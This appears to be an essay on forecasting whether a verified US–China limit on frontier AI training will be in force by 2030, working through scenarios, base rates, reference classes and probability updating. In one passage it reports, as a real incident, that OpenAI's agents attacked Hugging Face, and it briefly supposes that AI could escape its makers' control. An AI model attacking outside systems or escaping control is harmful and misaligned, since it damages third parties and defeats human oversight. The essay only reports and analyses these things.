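Simple changes to the question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the narrower group. When the question asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, only 25% made this mistake, and the share fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Someone judging a scenario can similarly picture 100 possible futures and estimate how many get past each step.

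### What base rates add

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each problem as unique. They take an "inside view", basing their predictions on the plan in front of them and neglecting how similar plans turned out. The "outside view" starts with the results of those similar plans.

Kahneman had made this mistake himself, on a team writing a school textbook about judgment and decision-making. By his account in McKinsey Quarterly, he asked its members to privately write down how long the draft would take, and every answer was between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had just given a similarly optimistic estimate, how comparable groups had fared. According to Collins's *The outside view*, the expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten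 years. He also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight years to finish, and nobody used it.

That is a single anecdote, and people repeat it because it makes the point so well. Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a series in which university teams competed to predict political and economic events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the winning team randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of less than an hour. Its topics included comparison classes, averaging and common biases. The volunteers then answered questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers scored them by the squared gap between each forecast and what happened, and the trained forecasters did 6% to 12% better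 than the untrained ones in all four years.

In the last year, trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Only using comparison classes was clearly associated with better accuracy. Thinking about the power players and their preferences, as most commentary on Trump and Xi does, had no clear association with accuracy.

People don't always know how they reached a judgment, so the boxes they tick to describe their reasoning are weak evidence. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) instead used software to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. The use of comparison classes had a correlation with accuracy of 0.18 among 485 forecasters in a 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the earlier series. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about a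 tenth of the variation in accuracy. In the earlier series, working in a team improved scores about twice as much as training did. Better forecasters were also more likely to weigh conflicting perspectives in their explanations, which is difficult for someone relying on a single story or statistic.

These results apply only loosely to an AI treaty. The 2019 questions were open for 97 days on average, and many concerned events with plenty of recent precedents. Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a North Korean missile launch, where a forecaster can look up the date of the last one. A verified limit on AI is years away at best and has only a few rough precedents. The tournaments are a good reason to start from history, but they don't show that forecasts based on it are nearly as accurate over four years as over three months.

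Forecasters trained in scenario thinking also did well in the tournaments. In the first year, Chang and colleagues gave 113 forecasters a different course, which taught them to question assumptions, identify the main causes and consider the best and worst cases. These forecasters scored 11% better than untrained ones, while those who took the course on probability scored 10% better. Unlike reading one long story, the scenario course required trainees to consider several ways events could go.

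### What scenarios are good for

Unlike a base rate of 10%, a scenario can give a government something to act on by showing which step is missing and when somebody would have to take it.

The AI Futures Project thinks that anyone with an ambitious AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether any government or company would gain by behaving differently. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. Some offer little beyond an appealing value such as democracy, while others don't address the main danger. For example, a law that makes developers pay for harm may have no effect on whether a company keeps using a model it doesn't trust when it is racing a rival two months behind.

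The group's own plan, for the United States and China to pause before AI could outperform human programmers, also had a gap. While writing it, the group noticed that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist, so it added a crash programme for verification, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. The group also changed its advice about what to do now.

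This is good evidence that scenarios help planners. Adding the programme improved the plan, but it also made the scenario less probable because one more thing now has to happen. Forecasters therefore have to lower their estimate, even if planners can reasonably be pleased with the change.

Scenarios can also reveal a condition that everyone has taken for granted. Daniel Kokotajlo gave an example from the Second World War in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Before the Battle of Midway, Japanese commanders tested their plan in war games. In one, the officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know the attack was coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. The game showed that the plan depended on surprise,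 although it could not show how likely an ambush was.

Scenarios are most useful where there are no precedents. No government has ever decided whether to let a rival's inspectors watch it train frontier AI, so there is no base rate for such decisions. A writer can still reason forward from what people know about chip factories, inspections and each side's interests. The result may be wrong, but critics can identify exactly which step they dispute. One reader of the AI Futures Project's essay objected that it is a mistake to expect President Trump to follow the national interest when ego or whim seems to drive many of his decisions. If that reader is right, a scenario in which a deal depends on steady calculation in Washington is less likely.

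The group accepts that a plausible story is not enough to show that a policy is good. It compares a scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which the client should demand but shouldn't treat as settling who gets the contract. It also warns against relying on one story. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* offers several and leaves out government interventions, so that officials can add a policy to each and see what changes.

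### Multiplying the steps

Suppose someone wants to estimate the probability that a US–China cap on frontier training will be in force, with working verification, by the end of 2030. A typical scenario has five steps. The probabilities below are invented to show how the method works.

| Step | Probability if the steps are unrelated | Probability if earlier steps help later ones |
|---|---|---|
| An alarming event or trend acts as a trigger | 0.5 | 0.5 |
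| Leaders of both countries become convinced they need a limit | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Verification is ready | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both sides find the terms acceptable | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both governments adopt the limit and put it into force | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| All five | 2.4% | 10% |

None of the steps looks hopeless, but in the middle column only about one future in forty passes them all. That estimate is probably too low because it treats the steps as independent. Leaders are more likely to want a limit after a trigger than without one. If they are convinced in 70% of futures with a trigger and 10% of futures without, the overall figure is still 40%, but the 70% applies here because the scenario includes a trigger. Convinced leaders would also spend more on verification and accept worse terms. Accounting for these links makes the probability about four times higher.

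One step can also make a later one less likely. Alarm can make governments more protective, as it did in Washington over Anthropic's Mythos model. If a trigger cut the chance of acceptable terms from 0.6 to 0.3 in this way, the overall probability would be 5%.

The five steps describe only one route to a limit. The essay *Burdensome Details* recommends lowering an estimate for every "and" in a prediction, but also looking for other causes that could lead to the same outcome. The next table adds three other routes. All four are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added.

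| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps, with links | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 10.1% |
| Leaders are convinced without a trigger, for example by voters | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.8% |
| A trigger convinces leaders before the equipment is ready, and they order a shutdown that human inspectors can check | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 | 2.1% |
| Leaders are not convinced but accept a limit as part of a wider bargain | 0.6 × 0.01 | 0.6% |
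| Any route | | 13.5% |

The other routes add about a third to the estimate. Each is minor in this example, but the last could matter more than the main scenario if leaders could easily agree for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

Unlike a forgotten route, a forgotten step makes the estimate too high. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A pointed out that the plan depends on an unstated step. Politicians would have to see AI and the rivalry with China as a single problem by 2028, although most now treat them separately. The commenter also noted that the US government never takes over the AI companies in the plan, though a takeover could be popular with voters and would change who had to agree to a deal. If there were a 70% chance that politicians came to see the two problems as one, and the table had not already allowed for it, the probability of the main route would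 fall from about 10% to 7%.

### Starting from history

The other method starts with a base rate and adjusts it for new evidence. Suppose past cases suggest a 10% chance of a verified limit by the end of 2030, and the two governments then jointly test verification equipment. A forecaster thinks such a test is three times more likely if a deal is coming than if it isn't.

Picture 1,000 futures. In 100 there is a deal, and in 900 there is not. If the joint test happens in 60% of the futures with a deal and 20% of the others, it happens in 60 and 180 of them. A deal follows in 60 of those 240 futures, which is 25%. The same sum in odds is

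1:9 × 3 = 3:9, or 25%.

Most news should change the estimate much less. Friendly summits would be common even if no limit were coming, because both presidents want trade deals and good publicity. If a summit statement about AI happened in 90% of futures with a deal and 75% of those without one, the statement would raise the estimate only from 10% to about 12%. Silence is also evidence, and if the governments had clearly decided against a joint test, the estimate would fall from 10% to about 5%.

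According to his interviewer at Lawfare, Kokotajlo made an adjustment of this kind after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, raising his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cutting his probability for the default race from 30% to 20%. The rise to 18% implies that he thought the events of that period were only about 1.2 times as likely if Plan A was coming as if it was not. That seems a sensible update for one alarming incident.

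A petition from 1,000 employees of AI companies also encouraged him. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate the slowdown internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition. It is mostly evidence about whether the American industry would resist a limit, and is very weak evidence about what the Chinese government would accept.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. The September and November promises about AI both came from a year in which the two presidents met often, so they are partly the same piece of news. Applying the factor of three twice to one development would raise the estimate to 50% instead of 25%. The base rate may also already include the evidence. Some past negotiations involved crises, so a forecaster who starts from their record and then raises the estimate a lot because AI might cause a crisis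 is counting crises twice.

### Which history to use

The 10% needs a source, and different sets of past cases give very different figures. The next table reuses the record of past agreements, including the five failed attempts at a verified limit, and shows how many cases led to an agreement that took effect within four years of the first proposal. The cutoff is four years because the end of 2030 is about that far away.

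| Reference class | In effect within four years | Starting estimate | After evidence three times likelier if a deal is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified nuclear limits, with failures | 1 of 8 | 13% | 30% |
| All verified limits, with failures | 1 of 12 | 8% | 21% |
| All listed arms agreements, with failures | 5 of 19 | 26% | 52% |
| Verified US–China limits | None in about 12 four-year periods since 1979 | 7% | 19% |
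| Crisis channels | 3 of 4 | 75% | 90% |

The estimate for US–China limits is above zero because an agreement could still happen even though none has so far. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1 in 14. This figure is crude because neither government sought such a limit for most of the years in the record.

The same evidence gives a final estimate anywhere from 19% to 90%, depending on the reference class, so someone who chooses the class after deciding what to believe can get almost any number in that range.

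Most of these differences come from mixing different kinds of agreement. Four of the five quick successes among all arms agreements had no verification, so the 26% is mainly the chance of getting a promise or a communication channel. The record of crisis channels is a good guide to the incident channel announced in September but a very poor guide to a cap on training. Even within US–China relations, the answer depends on what counts as an agreement, since the military memoranda and the cyber commitment each took less than two and a half years.

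Verified nuclear limits are the closest match in what governments must do, since each side lets a rival check something it considers vital. The US–China record is the closest match politically. The base rate is 13% for the nuclear limits and 7% for the US–China record, so 10% is a reasonable round figure. It is probably a little high, because the only quick success in the nuclear class was New START, which renewed an existing treaty, and because the count starts when a government proposes a limit, which neither government has yet done for AI.

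### Is AI too different?

These cases may be a poor guide to AI, because none involved a technology that advanced as fast or could escape its makers' control. The AI Futures Project gives an example of how history can mislead. A government might expect retraining to work again because past automation created new jobs, but retraining won't help displaced workers if AI can do the new jobs too.

This argument works because it identifies a specific difference and shows which step it changes. The claim that AI is unprecedented does neither by itself. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people nearly always think their own case is special. Negotiators have particular reason to think so, because they know their own talks in detail and know much less about the ones that failed. Chang and colleagues found that comparison classes helped even with events that some sceptics considered unique, such as whether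 Greece would leave the eurozone.

The speed of AI progress does set this case apart from past negotiations. It might hasten an agreement, but it also leaves less time to reach one. Leaders might be frightened into acting sooner, and AI systems might help engineers design verification equipment, a task that caused much of the delay in past negotiations. AI systems would do much less to speed up a Senate vote or persuade a security ministry to admit foreign inspectors. For a limit proposed in early 2027 to be in force by the end of 2030, the governments would have to move nearly three times as fast as the historical median. If negotiations took half the historical median time, the limit would take effect in late 2032, about four years after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

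That date is uncertain too. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his median estimate was 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027*, rose as high as 2030 in late 2025 and has since fallen to about 2028. A forecast that sets history aside because of AI's speed depends on that date, so it is subject to the same uncertainty.

Danger is a weaker reason to expect a quick agreement. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy within a year of destroying two cities with atomic bombs. The plan failed, and the superpowers didn't limit their missile launchers until 1972. People who stress the danger of AI are often explaining why the world needs an agreement rather than how likely one is.

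An AI system, unlike a nuclear weapon, might act against the country that built it, so both governments have a selfish reason to be careful. This makes AI more like a nuclear reactor than a missile. After Chernobyl, governments accepted a duty to warn each other of accidents, but they did not agree to cap the number of reactors or let a rival decide how to run them. The comparison therefore gives more reason for optimism about channels for reporting incidents than about limits on AI, unless leaders conclude that no country can build superintelligence safely on its own.

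How much these differences should count is a matter of judgment, but we can calculate how much they would have to count to support a given forecast. Raising the probability from 10% to 50% would require AI's special features to multiply the odds by nine, which is three times the factor for the joint test. Raising it to 90% would require a factor of 81. A moderate adjustment for these features is easy to defend, but nobody has published evidence that would justify one this large.

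### A procedure

Scenarios and base rates work best as checks on each other. The steps below combine them, using the verified cap by the end of 2030 as an example.

1. Define the agreement. Say what it limits, who must join, and whether the date is for signature, entry into force or working verification. In the example, both governments must have a cap on frontier training in force by 31 December 2030 and be able to detect the cheating they most fear.

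2. Choose several reference classes before calculating anything, and include failed attempts. Drop a class if its successes were mostly a different kind of agreement. The remaining classes here give 7–13%, or somewhat less because nobody has proposed a cap yet.

3. List the scenario's conditions and estimate each one assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Then add other routes. Participants in a *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* wrote their stories about the arrival of superintelligence in five stages and discussed how their forecasts would change if events had followed the story up to each stage. This is a good way to find out which step matters most. With the invented numbers above, the result is between 2.4% and 13.5%.

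4. Update on new evidence, counting each development once. For every item, estimate how often it would appear if no deal were coming. The announcements of 2026 probably deserve a factor only slightly above one, because they concerned talks, warnings and promises.

5. State a range, and say what would change it. Several people should do this separately before they compare answers, since Kahneman's colleagues show how easily a group with the same plan can agree on the wrong number. For the example, a range of about 3–15% seems reasonable. Someone near the bottom thinks the steps are mostly unrelated, while someone near the top thinks that alarm would make all the later steps easier. A successful joint test of verification equipment, if it deserved the factor of three, would raise the range to about 8–35%.
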